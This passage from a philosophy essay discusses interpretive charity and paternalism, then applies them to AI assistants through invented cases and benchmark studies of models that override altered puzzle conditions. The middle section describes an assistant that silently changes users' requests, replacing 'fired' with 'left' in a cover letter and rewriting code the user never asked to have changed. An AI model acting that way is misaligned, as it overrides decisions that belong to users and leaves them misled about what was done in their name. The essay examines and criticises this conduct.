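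In this way, an interpreter who fails to find a convincing version of what the speaker meant discovers an objection to it. Stevens doesn't insist that the interpreter learn the speaker's outlook first. A listener might begin with a reading that makes sense to her, offer it to the speaker, and learn about his outlook from how he corrects that reading.

Stevens doubts that readers can avoid toxic charity just by keeping their changes small, because even a small change may lead them away from the speaker's reason, as changing Gold's "every" to "most" did. But Gold's wording was the best evidence that this change was wrong, so a reader who wants to know what a speaker meant still has to stay close to the words.

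Emic charity can also misrepresent people. Stevens says it lowers the risk of producing a version the speaker wouldn't recognise, and it probably does. But people sometimes give arguments that are weak even by their own standards. Martin may have mentioned his daughter only because she was on his mind. Ruth would then have attributed to him a philosophy of streets that she built from a few stray remarks, much as Mary Douglas feared doing to the Lele. Complex charity doesn't correct this mistake if Ruth treats her emic reading as settled. She needs to treat it as a hypothesis about Martin and be ready to find that he argued badly.

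### When charity to one side is unfair to the other

Jim Hoft's defence of Eric Cantor made a reasonable interviewer look foolish. Lewiński argues that anyone judging a dispute faces this problem whenever the two sides disagree about what an ambiguous remark means.

He imagines two graduate students talking about a sold-out concert. One says that the weekend wasn't so bad, because "some of us managed to get a ticket". The other asks how many. In ordinary conversation "some" suggests at least three people, but in logic one is enough. Suppose only one of the friends got a ticket. If someone judging the dispute takes "some" to mean one or more, the remark is true, and a critic who insists on three is attacking a straw man. If the judge takes it to mean three or more, the remark is false and the critic is right.

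Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity. The principle requires the judge to be charitable to arguers, and both students are arguers. But nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and the judge can't favour both readings.

He resolves the paradox by making charity a last resort. The judge should first look for a clear meaning, and then for one that both sides accept. If the judge can't consult them, the next step is to look for a reading that is charitable to both. When all of this fails, who gets the benefit of the doubt depends on the setting. In a classroom, it goes to the person making the claim. Criminal trials and academic reviews require a high standard of proof, so there it goes to the critic, and a judge should not read a prosecutor's ambiguous sentence charitably.

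The paradox is less serious if the aim is to find out what the speaker meant. If the student meant that one person got in, a judge who says so is not being unfair to the critic, and can add that the misunderstanding was natural. The conflict returns when there is no evidence of what the student meant. Favouring one side is then a decision about who should be disadvantaged by the ambiguity. Lewiński's rule is a sensible way to make that decision, but the judge shouldn't present the result as a finding about what the student meant.

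Lewiński also denies that the arguers themselves owe each other charity. He compares argument to chess, where a player attacks the opponent's weakest point. On this view, both sides help to test a claim by trying to win, and someone who goes easy on an opponent may spoil the test. Stevens accepts much of this when both people care more about the truth than about winning and are about equally good at arguing. Otherwise, the contest tests their wits more than their reasons. Ruth and Martin may not be equally good at arguing, since Ruth speaks at public meetings every month and Martin may never have spoken at one.

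Stevens concludes that the effort people owe depends on the kind of argument they are having. A deliberation like Martin's meeting calls for more charity than a debate, because its purpose is to collect everyone's relevant reasons. Stevens also concludes that more powerful people bear more responsibility for the kind of argument it is. If a professor attacks a doctoral candidate's talk, the candidate may not dare to suggest a more cooperative discussion.

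### Charity and mental economy

Some apparent charity may have nothing to do with respect. When someone says "Socrates is a man, therefore he is mortal", listeners supply the unstated premise without effort, though textbooks treat doing so as charity. Paglieri (2007), in *No More Charity, Please!*, explains this practice by parsimony, the need to economise on time, attention and memory. Speakers leave out what they don't need to say, and sometimes steps they no longer remember. Listeners fill the gaps because an argument may contain useful information.

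On Paglieri's account, listeners are mainly constructing a good argument for their own use, whether or not the speaker had it in mind. Interpreting someone too favourably may then be an acceptable mistake, since the procedures logicians propose to prevent it would take more effort than preventing it is worth.

If Paglieri is right, a listener who fills a gap deserves no special credit for kindness. The brother who understood "oven" as "fridge" was just getting the breakfast things put away. A premise the listener supplied would also be poor evidence of what the speaker thought, because the listener may have chosen it for being useful to her. Paglieri and Woods (2011), in *Enthymematic parsimony*, reject some versions of charity and find others compatible with this account, but they think parsimony is still needed to explain why people presume fair treatment.

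Stevens agrees with Paglieri about automatic understanding. She reserves the word "charity" for cases where a listener resists the automatic reading to consider whether there is a stronger one. This protects the duty of charity she argues for from Paglieri's objection, but it also means charity always takes extra effort.

There is a little experimental evidence on what people assume about one another's reasoning. In *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation*, Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues (2024) took up Thagard and Nisbett's rule 3, that we should not judge people irrational without an account of how they are going wrong. They reasoned that people who follow this rule should expect others to draw the same conclusions from the same information, unless there is reason to expect a difference.

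In their first study, 232 people recruited online read six short dialogues containing fallacious arguments. One argument was that a policy was harmless because research had not found any harm. On a scale from 0 to 100, some participants rated how convinced they now were, and others rated how convinced the person in the dialogue should be. The averages were 46.13 for themselves and 47.00 for the other person. The Bayes factor was 26.83, meaning the results were about 27 times as likely if the two kinds of rating differed trivially or not at all as if they differed by more. In four more dialogues, a friend or an enemy, who was either a doctor or a musician, vouched for an invented medical product. The averages were again close, at 49.01 and 48.07.

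These results are limited evidence about charity, because participants rated how convinced the other person *should* be, and anyone who finds an argument weak will probably say that others should find it weak too. Participants didn't predict what the other person would think, or choose between two readings of an unclear remark. The exact Bayes factor also deserves some caution, because the researchers used a test for paired answers although different people gave the two sets of ratings.

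The second study comes closer to emic charity. Madsen and colleagues asked 100 people in the UK to rate the expertise and trustworthiness of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition. The participants also estimated how a staunch supporter would rate each man. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave Sunak 0.31 for expertise and thought a supporter would give him 0.77. They then learned that each politician had backed a new policy. They rated how appropriate the policy was and estimated how a supporter would rate it.

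The researchers compared the answers with a Bayesian model that calculates how far an endorsement should move people, given how much they trust its source.

| Whose view of the policy | Model's prediction | Participants' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own, Sunak's policy | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| A Sunak supporter's | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Participants' own, Starmer's policy | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| A Starmer supporter's | 0.73 | 0.80 |

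Madsen and colleagues conclude that people expect political opponents to start from different beliefs but to reason from them in much the same way. However, the researchers didn't compare these estimates with the answers of real supporters. People may be willing to imagine another point of view and still get it wrong, which is the danger with emic charity. The researchers also warn that participants read the arguments on a screen, with little background information and nothing at stake.

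### When complex charity asks too much

Trying to see the world as someone else does can be risky as well as tiring. Stevens cites Scott Aikin's account of "red-pilling", in which recruiters for the American radical right try to immerse people in the movement's worldview until it replaces their own. Recruiters can exploit a listener who conscientiously tries to see the world as they do, especially if they argue better than she does.

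Other speakers hold views that demean the listener. In 2021 Stevens gave the example of someone who has plausibly suffered discrimination and has to deliberate with the people she accuses. To be cooperative, she might have to help them develop arguments that assume she is inferior. Stevens allows people to refuse charity when it would expose them to serious harm, and says it can be wrong for a powerful person to demand it.

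Stevens still thinks there is always something to regret when people argue without complex charity, even if they are right to do so. This seems true of someone who keeps arguing in bad faith and takes advantage of the other person's openness. It is less convincing about someone who walks away. On her own account, people take on the duty by choosing to argue, so a person who declines the argument hasn't deceived anyone.

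### Why asking the speaker may not be enough

Much of this effort goes into guessing what a speaker could tell us. Pruś and Sikora (2023) propose a "dialectical principle of charity", a few steps people can take during an argument to make sure they understand each other and aren't being misled by cognitive bias. They base it on a rule by Ignatius Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits. Loyola wrote that Christians should be readier to put a good interpretation on a neighbour's statement than to condemn it. If they can't, they should ask how the neighbour means it, and if he means it wrongly, they should correct him with love.

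Loyola's rule allows that the neighbour may mean something wrong. Strong charity tends to hide such a mistake by finding a better meaning, whereas Loyola would have people discover and discuss it.

Stevens gives three reasons why asking doesn't make charity unnecessary:

- The speaker may be unable to put it any better. He may lack the skill, or may still be working out what his reasons are and need the listener's help.
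- The listener may not notice that there is another reading to ask about.
- Asking may be impractical or unwelcome. Social media can discourage patient questions, and in some company a request for clarification would be rude or embarrassing.

The unnoticed alternative is the hardest to deal with, because a rule about asking can't help a listener who has no doubt. Ruth thought she had understood Martin perfectly well. It took some charity, in Stevens's sense, to suspect that a man at a public meeting had more in mind than his own child's convenience. The other two reasons show that asking sometimes fails, but they don't excuse a listener who has a doubt and could easily raise it.

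A speaker may also accept a suggestion just because he likes it, as Alfredo might have done with his professor's. Ruth can reduce this risk by asking Martin why his daughter's walk matters to the decision before she suggests an answer. If he gets stuck, she can offer two or three possibilities, including one she thinks is wrong.

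## When acting on a corrected request is paternalistic

When Ruth misunderstood Martin at the public meeting, he could correct her before the council decided anything. A listener who acts on someone's words may leave no time for correction. The brother at breakfast, for example, had poured the milk away before his sister looked up. AI assistants can send messages, buy things and change files, so they too may act before the user can object.

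Suppose an assistant receives four requests and changes each of them without saying so:

- Colin asks it to email "Cathrine Doyle" about a meeting. All her earlier messages to him, which the assistant can read, are signed "Catherine". The assistant writes "Catherine".
- Joan asks it to buy her a train ticket to York for 31 April. April has thirty days. The assistant buys a ticket for 30 April.
- Tessa asks for a cover letter saying that her last employer fired her. The assistant writes that she "left".
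- Farid is a programmer. One of his tests, a short program that checks whether other software works, sometimes fails because it looks for a file before the software has finished saving it. He asks for a five-second delay before the check. The assistant adds no delay and rewrites the faulty code that saves the file.

These are silent corrections, in which the assistant acts on a changed version of a request without telling the person who made it. The cases are invented, and experiments would be needed to show how often assistants do this. Whether the changes would be paternalistic depends partly on what paternalism is.

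### Three definitions of paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1971), defined it roughly as interfering with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. Most of his examples were laws, such as those that make motorcyclists wear helmets. He later wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, which gives a broader definition with three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something if:

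1. it interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other person has not consented to it;
3. the only reason for doing it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

The second condition covers people who object and people who don't know what someone is doing to them, so it can cover Tessa, who can't object to a word she hasn't noticed. The first condition is the hardest to apply. Threats and lies clearly meet it, but the entry describes a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and leaves open whether hiding them limits his liberty or autonomy at all.

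Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism, which Begon sets out in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, doesn't require any loss of liberty. For Shiffrin, someone acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgment for another person's, on the assumption that hers is better, in order to affect that person's interests or matters legitimately under that person's control. So refusing to help a friend build shelves is paternalistic if you refuse because you think she should learn carpentry and don't trust her to learn it without a push.

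Shiffrin also counts some actions as paternalistic that aren't for the person's good. In one of her examples, someone is asking a question at a conference when another participant, sure they can put it more eloquently, interrupts and asks it instead. Begon reports that few philosophers share Shiffrin's view of this case.

Jonathan Quong's definition is narrower. It counts someone as acting paternalistically only if they are trying to improve another person's welfare, interests or values with regard to a particular decision or situation. They must also be motivated by a negative judgment about that person's ability to handle the situation well, even with the relevant information. The judgment may be about the person's reasoning, willpower or control of emotion. Quong says that supplying a fact someone lacks through no fault of their own implies no such judgment.

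Here, paternalism means overriding a person's choice for their own good in a matter that is theirs to decide. The idea of a person's own affairs comes from Shiffrin, and the benevolent reason comes from Dworkin. This definition excludes the interrupter at the conference, who is presumptuous but isn't acting for the questioner's good.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

Philosophers who oppose paternalism usually allow one kind of interference, which they explain with John Stuart Mill's example in *On Liberty* (1859) of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version, he speaks only Japanese, and the people nearby can't warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him go, even if he means to die. A hard paternalist thinks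 it may sometimes be right to stop him anyway.

Joel Feinberg gave the soft position its best-known form in *Legal Paternalism* (1971). *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes his rule that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is. Feinberg thought that a choice made in ignorance or under coercion could be as alien to us as someone else's choice. Preventing it therefore doesn't override anything we have decided.

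The example supports less interference than it may seem to, because the bystanders may hold the man back only until he understands, and only because they have no quicker way to tell him. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), an article about the moral failures of AI systems meant to help people, makes the second limit a separate condition, under which paternalism is unjustified if the helper can give people the information they need to make an informed choice. An assistant can almost always do this during a conversation, because a sentence is enough.

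Soft paternalism can also be used to justify a great deal of interference. Feinberg's conditions for a fully voluntary choice include knowing the relevant facts, being calm and having thought carefully, and few requests to an assistant would meet them all. Begon warns that people who already distrust a group may be too quick to assume that its members aren't choosing voluntarily. Tessa might know perfectly well how "fired" would sound to an employer, but if her request contained some mistakes in English, an assistant could easily conclude that she didn't. Begon also quotes Richard Arneson's remark that a person's settled values may include a liking for impetuous decisions. Someone who dashes off instructions may prefer the occasional mistake to constant checking.

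### The four requests compared

Colin's assistant did what he meant. His request contained a typing error, and Catherine Doyle's own messages show how she spells her name, so correcting it doesn't override any choice he made. Without those messages, the assistant might have chosen "Catherine" only because that spelling is more common. That would be careless, since Colin may know someone called Cathrine, but it wouldn't be paternalistic, because the change wouldn't be for Colin's good.

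31 April doesn't exist, so the assistant doesn't override Joan by not booking it. If she had also written "the last day of the month", she would have meant 30 April. Without that phrase, she may have meant 1 May or typed the wrong month. Soft paternalism would justify holding off the purchase. Buying a ticket for a different day is more like leading Mill's man across another bridge than stopping him from crossing the unsafe one.

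Even so, the purchase is probably a bad guess rather than paternalism. The assistant has made a decision that belongs to Joan, but its guess doesn't imply that she would decide badly. The purchase would be paternalistic if the assistant had chosen 30 April because the trains are quieter then and Joan could do with a rest.

Tessa's case is the clearest of the four. She said "fired", and there is no sign that she meant anything else. How she describes her past to an employer is her decision. Her referee may mention the dismissal anyway, or she may only want to work for people who know about it. Someone who thinks the word will lose her an interview can tell her so without changing the letter.

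"Left" isn't exactly false, because someone who was fired has also left. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats true but misleading statements as a form of deception, and this one could mislead both the prospective employer, who may think Tessa resigned, and Tessa, who may think the employer knows she didn't. At the interview she will have to answer for a sentence she didn't choose. She can put her own word back if she reads the draft and notices the change, but not if the assistant sends the application itself.

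Farid's assistant has probably served his purpose, a working test, but not by the means he asked for. The new code may be better by any programmer's standards, but Farid could still have wanted the delay. He may have been trying to find out whether timing caused the failures. The faulty code may belong to another team, or he may have to release the software tonight and want the smallest possible change.

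The table compares the three definitions, treating the assistant for now as if it were a human secretary with reasons of its own.

| Silent correction | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catherine" for "Cathrine" | No | No | No |
| 30 April for 31 April | Only if the day was chosen for Joan's good | Only if the secretary claims to know better which day suits her | No, if she only lacked a fact |
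| "Left" for "fired" | Yes, if only for Tessa's good | Yes | Yes, if the secretary doubts her ability to judge what will help her |
| New code for a delay | Yes, if only for Farid's good | Yes, if the choice was his to make | Yes, if for his good and from doubt about his judgment |

### The charge against assistants

The charge of paternalism can be set out as an argument:

1. The assistant acts on something the user neither said nor meant.
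2. It does so because it judges this to be better for the user.
3. The matter is the user's to decide.
4. The user has not consented to the change.
5. Acting in this way treats the user paternalistically, and there is at least a presumption against doing so.
6. The assistant therefore treats the user in a way that needs a justification.

The first premise rules out Colin's case. Saying what the user "must have meant" isn't enough to rule out the other changes too. A defender of those changes might argue that Tessa must have meant "left", because no sensible applicant would volunteer that she had been dismissed. But the only evidence for this is the defender's own view of what is sensible, which can't outweigh the plain word she used.

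Farid asked for a delay, presumably because he wanted the test to be reliable. That goal doesn't make his request mean "make this test reliable". Similarly, if you order coffee to stay awake, you haven't ordered a caffeine tablet, even though it might work better.

The distinction matters more as software infers motives from people's behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system called DAWN that uses such inferences to generate actions for the user. The paper names paternalism as a risk and notes that the confident wording of AI outputs often hides subjective judgments. It suggests letting users edit what the system proposes or give it an idea of their own to refine. Even a correctly inferred motive may not amount to a request, because there are usually several ways to satisfy it and the user has asked for at most one.

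The third premise is true of Tessa's letter and Joan's journey. It is less clear for Farid, whose employer may have rules about how to fix a failing test. Begon notes that Shiffrin gives no account of what falls within a person's legitimate control. Ownership alone doesn't settle it, since the company may own the code but have left this decision to Farid. Tessa's letter goes out under her name, and a speaker's standing to decide what she will stand by is a further reason to count the letter as hers.

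### Whose motive is it?

All three definitions require the paternalist to have a certain kind of reason, and it is doubtful that software has reasons. In *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, Kühler (2021) considers apps that use AI to steer people towards healthier habits. He accepts that these apps have no intentions and no idea of what is good for anyone. But they pursue a goal their programmers have defined in measurable terms, and they select the means of reaching it on their own. Kühler thinks behaving as if they had a paternalist's motive is enough to make them paternalistic. A small change to Dworkin's definition would then cover them.

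Kühler also holds that the app itself is the paternalist in such cases. He compares it to an older child whose parents have told him to look after a younger one. Even if the parents are ultimately behaving paternalistically, so is the older child when he interferes. This comparison assumes too much, because a child can understand why a rule is good for the younger one and can be blamed for enforcing it stupidly. Kühler himself says that health apps can't take part in a debate about reasons, so people have to justify the apps' goals.

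It is simpler to look for the motive in the people who made the software. Suppose a gym has views about its customers' diets and sets its vending machine to drop a bottle of water whenever someone pays for cola. The customers would rightly complain to the gym, because the motive is the gym's. Similarly, if a developer thought job applicants were too naive to soften damaging facts themselves and trained an assistant to do it for them, the developer would have treated Tessa paternalistically even without having heard of her.

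General-purpose assistants may not have such a simple history. Their developers often write down how they want a model to behave, and the document may forbid what the model does. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with a written specification, includes a principle about paternalism, under which a model should treat users as intelligent adults. If a request carries risks that the user may not have considered, the model should explain them and then respect the user's choice, because substituting its own judgment in a matter that is legitimately the user's "usurps a choice". This is very close to Shiffrin's definition of paternalism.

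Suppose a developer adopts that principle and its assistant still writes "left". Perhaps the people who rated sample letters during training preferred the ones that sounded confident, and nobody thought about dismissals. In that case no one has judged that Tessa can't be trusted to describe her own career.

*Beneficent Intelligence* would still allow a complaint against the developer. It says that unjustified paternalism can occur when someone designs or buys an AI product to help people without understanding the goals and values that define a good life for them. This would include developers who never considered applicants like Tessa. But it uses the word "paternalism" too loosely, because failing to find out what people value is a kind of negligence, and a negligent helper doesn't have to think she knows better than the people she is helping.

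Another account that doesn't depend on motive looks at what an action expresses. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), argues that paternalism is objectionable because it implies that the other person can't make good judgments for herself. He thinks it is wrong in the way an insult is, whatever anyone intended. This fits Tessa's experience if she notices the change, since she will probably feel corrected like a child by a teacher. The account is less convincing if nobody meant anything by the change, just as pebbles blown by the wind into the shape of a rude word don't insult the people who read it.

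The second premise is therefore true only when someone behind the assistant thinks that changes of this kind are good for users. When nobody does, Tessa has still lost a choice without knowing it, and she can reasonably ask the developer to fix the fault. If the developer hears about her letter and keeps the behaviour because softened letters get people more interviews, it is then acting on the belief that the change is good for users.

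### Does using an assistant amount to consent?

People choose to use assistants partly because they don't have to spell everything out. Colin would be annoyed if the assistant asked about every typing error. It might seem that he and the others have agreed in advance to any sensible changes it makes.

Kühler rejects this argument as applied to health apps. Someone who installs a meal-planning app agrees to receive suggestions but may not know that the app has stopped suggesting certain foods, and people can't consent to what they don't know about. In his example, you have given a friend general permission to influence your everyday decisions, but you could still complain if the friend hid good options from you because he thought they wouldn't benefit you.

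How far consent extends depends on what the user could expect. Authors who hire a copy-editor agree to punctuation changes they will never notice, but not to changes in what the book claims. If Tessa had asked the assistant to make her letter sound more professional, she would have accepted new wording for nearly every sentence, but not a different account of how her last job ended. She could allow that too by writing "change anything you think will put them off", and then the fourth premise would be false.

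Dworkin discusses a case in which consent clearly justifies refusing a request. Odysseus orders his men to tie him to the mast and to ignore any later order to release him, because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. The men know exactly which requests he meant and why he expected them to be bad ones. Someone who signs up for an AI assistant has given no such instruction.

Dworkin compares more general agreements to a "more-or-less blank check", which needs carefully defined limits. He asks which restrictions fully rational people would accept as insurance against their own ignorance and weakness of will. He suggests they might accept some that protect goods such as health, which people need whatever else they want from life. Almost anyone would agree to an assistant that refused to buy a ticket for a day that doesn't exist, but it is much less likely that everyone would agree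 to one that hid their dismissals, since some people would rather lose a job than get it on a misunderstanding.

Tessa might have said yes if the assistant had asked her, but that isn't consent. Begon reports an example from Daniel Groll in which a doctor, worried that a patient will refuse surgery, operates before the patient regains consciousness. The doctor has acted paternalistically even if the patient would have chosen the operation, because the purpose of acting early was to avoid hearing the answer. Staying silent because users might say no is equally suspect in an assistant. If Tessa gets the job and is grateful, that isn't consent either. Dworkin describes parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will eventually see the point of them. That wager is reasonable with a six-year-old, but Tessa is an adult, and the assistant could have told her.

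### Serving a purpose by other means

Farid's assistant has the best defence because it left his purpose alone and only replaced a poor way of achieving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of interference weak paternalism. A weak paternalist would make people wear seat belts if they really prefer safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would also interfere with people who prefer convenience, on the grounds that they want the wrong thing.

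In a more everyday example from Kühler, you plan to take the bus to a concert, but your friend thinks the bus will be late, so she orders you a taxi. This is weak paternalism, because she wants you to get to the concert. It would be strong paternalism if she kept you at home because she thought concerts were a waste of your time.

Many people would be glad of the taxi, but you may have chosen the bus because it is cheap, or because someone you like takes the same one. In that case the bus was more than a way to get to the concert. Farid may also have had more than one reason for choosing the delay. If he wanted the smallest change he could make before tonight's release, the assistant has served one of his purposes but defeated another. It has also given him work, since someone must now check the new code.

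People who agree about the purpose of a request can still have a complaint when someone changes the means, even if the means matters only for that purpose. Shiffrin thinks it paternalistic to hide a smoker's cigarettes without permission, even if the smoker has said she wants to stop. She is entitled to decide how to give up, and to fail. This seems right about cigarettes, but it would be odd to feel the same about a software test. If Farid wasn't particularly attached to the delay, would have welcomed the new code and loses nothing by it, he has at most a very small complaint. Feinberg would object even to calling it small, because he denied that any interference with a person's control over their own life is trivial.

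Defenders of "nudges" offer a way to improve people's choices while respecting their purposes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, would put the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria but still let anyone take the cake. The assistant's rewrite fits this idea poorly, because Farid asked for one thing and received another. He can restore the delay only if he finds out that it is missing.

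One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is that a hidden nudge limits people's autonomy if they would reject its influence once they learned of it. Farid would not mind finding the new code if he only wanted a working test, but he would undo it at once if he was running an experiment. The assistant may have the same evidence in both cases, so a plausible guess about someone's purpose is a weak basis for an unannounced change.

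### Can a justified belief be disrespectful?

The fifth premise is that there is a presumption against paternalism. Quong bases this presumption on moral status. According to Turner's *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024), Quong argues that a paternalist makes a negative judgment about someone's rationality, emotion management or willpower. This judgment, he argues, denies or diminishes the person's equal moral status, and doing either is wrong.

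Turner rejects the second step. People can have equal moral status without being equally good at choosing, and everyone makes mistakes, so thinking that someone is making one now doesn't mean thinking she is inferior. Turner also cites the objection that it can't be wrong to hold a belief that the evidence supports, or to be moved by it to act. Fox (2019) likewise criticises accounts that identify paternalism by a negative judgment and use that judgment to explain why paternalism is a special insult.

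These objections are strong. Suppose research showed that applicants who mention a dismissal get half as many interviews. A developer who believed this would not be insulting Tessa, and would be doing her a favour by making sure the assistant told her. But the research couldn't show how much she should care about getting interviews compared with being open about her past.

Begon considers an account at the end of her survey that avoids the problem. On this view, distrust of someone's judgment may be justified, but the person's autonomy is a reason not to act on it. A returning officer may be certain, and correct, that a voter has misunderstood the tax policy of the party she supports, but he still has no right to alter her ballot paper. The presumption against changing Tessa's letter can rest on the same ground, even if she is a poor judge of cover letters.

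Turner argues that paternalism is often less objectionable from a distance. A general law doesn't single anyone out, whereas a friend who interferes makes a judgment about you in particular. A developer's policy may share this advantage, because it applies to millions of users. But unlike citizens, who can read a law and campaign against it, Tessa has no way to find out about a rule that affects only her drafts.

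### Refusals, advice and changes made for someone else

An assistant could have told Tessa openly that it wouldn't write a letter mentioning her dismissal. Shiffrin would call this paternalistic if the reason was Tessa's own good, just as in the case of the shelves. Quong takes a similar view of refusing to lend a friend £50 for fear that he will spend it on heroin. An open refusal can irritate and can rest on the same distrust as a silent correction, but it doesn't override Tessa's choice, because she knows she has no letter and can write one herself or go elsewhere.

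Advice leaves the decision with the user, so under *SIGMA*'s principle the model should give it before respecting the user's choice. But Begon reports George Tsai's argument that even rational persuasion can be paternalistic if someone offers reasons so early or so insistently that the other person has no chance to think it through. Beverley's adviser, who responded to a student's half-formed idea with a nearly complete plan, came close to this. An assistant could inform Tessa with one sentence about how employers react to "fired", but it would wear her down if it wrote five paragraphs every time she used the word.

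Some changes aren't made for the user's good. Suppose Tessa had asked for "left" and the assistant had written "fired" to avoid misleading the employer. She could object that it had put words in her mouth, but it would have been protecting the employer rather than her. Openly refusing to write "left" would protect the employer equally well.

People can also disguise a paternalistic rule as protection for others. Dworkin mentions a Rhode Island court that upheld a motorcycle helmet law on the grounds that injured riders might end up living at public expense, an argument he thought very dubious. A developer might similarly say that its assistant rewrote Farid's code for the sake of the software's users. One way to test this claim is to check whether the assistant makes the same change to a program that only Farid will ever run.

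Finally, a change may serve the developer. *SIGMA* warns against hedging for the model's own comfort, and a company could similarly keep unpleasant facts out of its product's writing for its own benefit, since cheerful letters may attract customers or prevent complaints. If that is why Tessa's letter says "left", the company hasn't treated her paternalistically, because it wasn't thinking of her good. It has still taken the same decision away from her, but for its own convenience, so it can't defend the change by saying it meant well.

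## What AI assistants have been found to change in users' requests and words

Colin, Joan, Tessa and Farid are fictional, but researchers have measured changes like those in their cases in puzzles, essays and code. A change alone rarely shows what caused it. The assistant may have treated odd wording as a slip and acted on something more sensible, as a charitable reader would. It may have misunderstood the request, or its developer may have set it up to make such changes. If charity is the cause, the change should make the request more sensible and should happen less often when the odd wording is clearly deliberate. A developer's policy usually appears in its documentation or produces the same change for every request of a certain kind.

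### Familiar puzzles with the difficulty removed

In *Misguided Attention*, the GitHub user cpldcpu (2024) collected prompts that resemble famous puzzles but have different and usually easier answers. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and pulling a lever would send it towards a living person. In another, a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage has to get only the goat across a river, which takes one trip. Every model cpldcpu tried on the river prompt gave the long solution to the original puzzle, in which all three must cross. By January 2025, cpldcpu was reporting steady improvement, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

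Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that long reasoning could also make matters worse. They altered competition mathematics problems and well-known puzzles to produce 164 questions for which the usual method gave the wrong answer. One was based on Fibonacci's puzzle about a growing rabbit population, but said the rabbits were permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model took this to mean "temporarily infertile" and worked out the usual growth. Another prompt stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated "not" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

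Jang and colleagues wanted to distinguish misreading a puzzle's altered conditions from overriding them, so they counted only attempts in which the model showed at the start of its reasoning that it had understood the conditions. The table gives the percentage of those attempts that reached the right answer.

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3 | 38.3 |
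| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 | 69.4 |

Jang and colleagues use the term "input distrust" for cases where a model attributes an unusual condition to a typo, a mistranslation or some other input error. This is the closest behaviour in these studies to strong charity. Like Melamed's historians, who decided that so great a philosopher could not have meant what he wrote, the model in effect rules out the possibility that anyone would ask about infertile rabbits. But "permanently" is not a likely slip for "temporarily", and the only evidence of a mistake is that the question is unusual. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions, its score on the altered competition problems rose from 33 per cent to between 38 and 45 per cent across three versions of the hint. A charitable reader told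 that the wording was deliberate should have improved much more.

These scores don't show that suspecting a typo is a bad habit in general. Jang and colleagues removed nonsensical conditions from their questions, so the odd wording was always intended. A model that treated every oddity as a typo would fail this test but might do well with people who type carelessly, and the researchers say that such suspicion is not inherently incorrect. A test of whether assistants suspect typos too often would have to mix deliberate oddities with real typos in the proportions that users produce them.

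More recent models still make the same kind of mistake. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which the calendar alone explains. Nine models answered every riddle ten times, without extended reasoning, and 100 adults answered six riddles each.

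| | Original riddles, % correct | Altered riddles, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Human participants | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Recall explains much of the models' failure on the altered riddles better than charity does. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the opening of every original riddle and measured how much of the rest it could recite. The better a model remembered a riddle, the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly, whereas a guess about the questioner's intent should not depend on how well the model remembers the original. There is a Gricean defense of the models, since each version of the cowboy riddle ends by asking how this is possible, which would be a strange thing to ask about a man who stays one night and leaves the next day.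 A cooperative listener might reasonably suspect a trick, but the human participants read the same words and mostly answered literally.

Extended reasoning may help some of these models. On the trick questions that *BrainBench* (2026) calls "default assumption hijack", models averaged 51.7 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 87 per cent, when it reasoned before answering. The benchmark also tests for the opposite failing, missing what people mean, with questions that depend on a speaker's practical or social intention. Models averaged 56.7 per cent on these, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 80.

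In medicine, giving the familiar answer to an altered question could harm patients. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on diagnostic cases that resembled typical ones but contained evidence for a different diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than less capable models on the ordinary cases, but its "bias trap rate", which measures how often a model keeps to the familiar diagnosis, was 60.9 per cent, much higher than theirs. Keeping to the familiar diagnosis is not charitable interpretation, because the altered details are evidence of a different illness rather than mistakes in describing a more common one.

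None of these figures measures how often assistants answer the wrong question in everyday use. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used "unpuzzles", famous puzzles altered to have trivial solutions. The people writing them had instructions to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to try again if they didn't. That is a sensible way to find a weakness but not to measure how common it is. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 puzzles, with different answers from the originals. The best of the eleven models they tested were almost perfect on the originals, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the variants, where humans did better.

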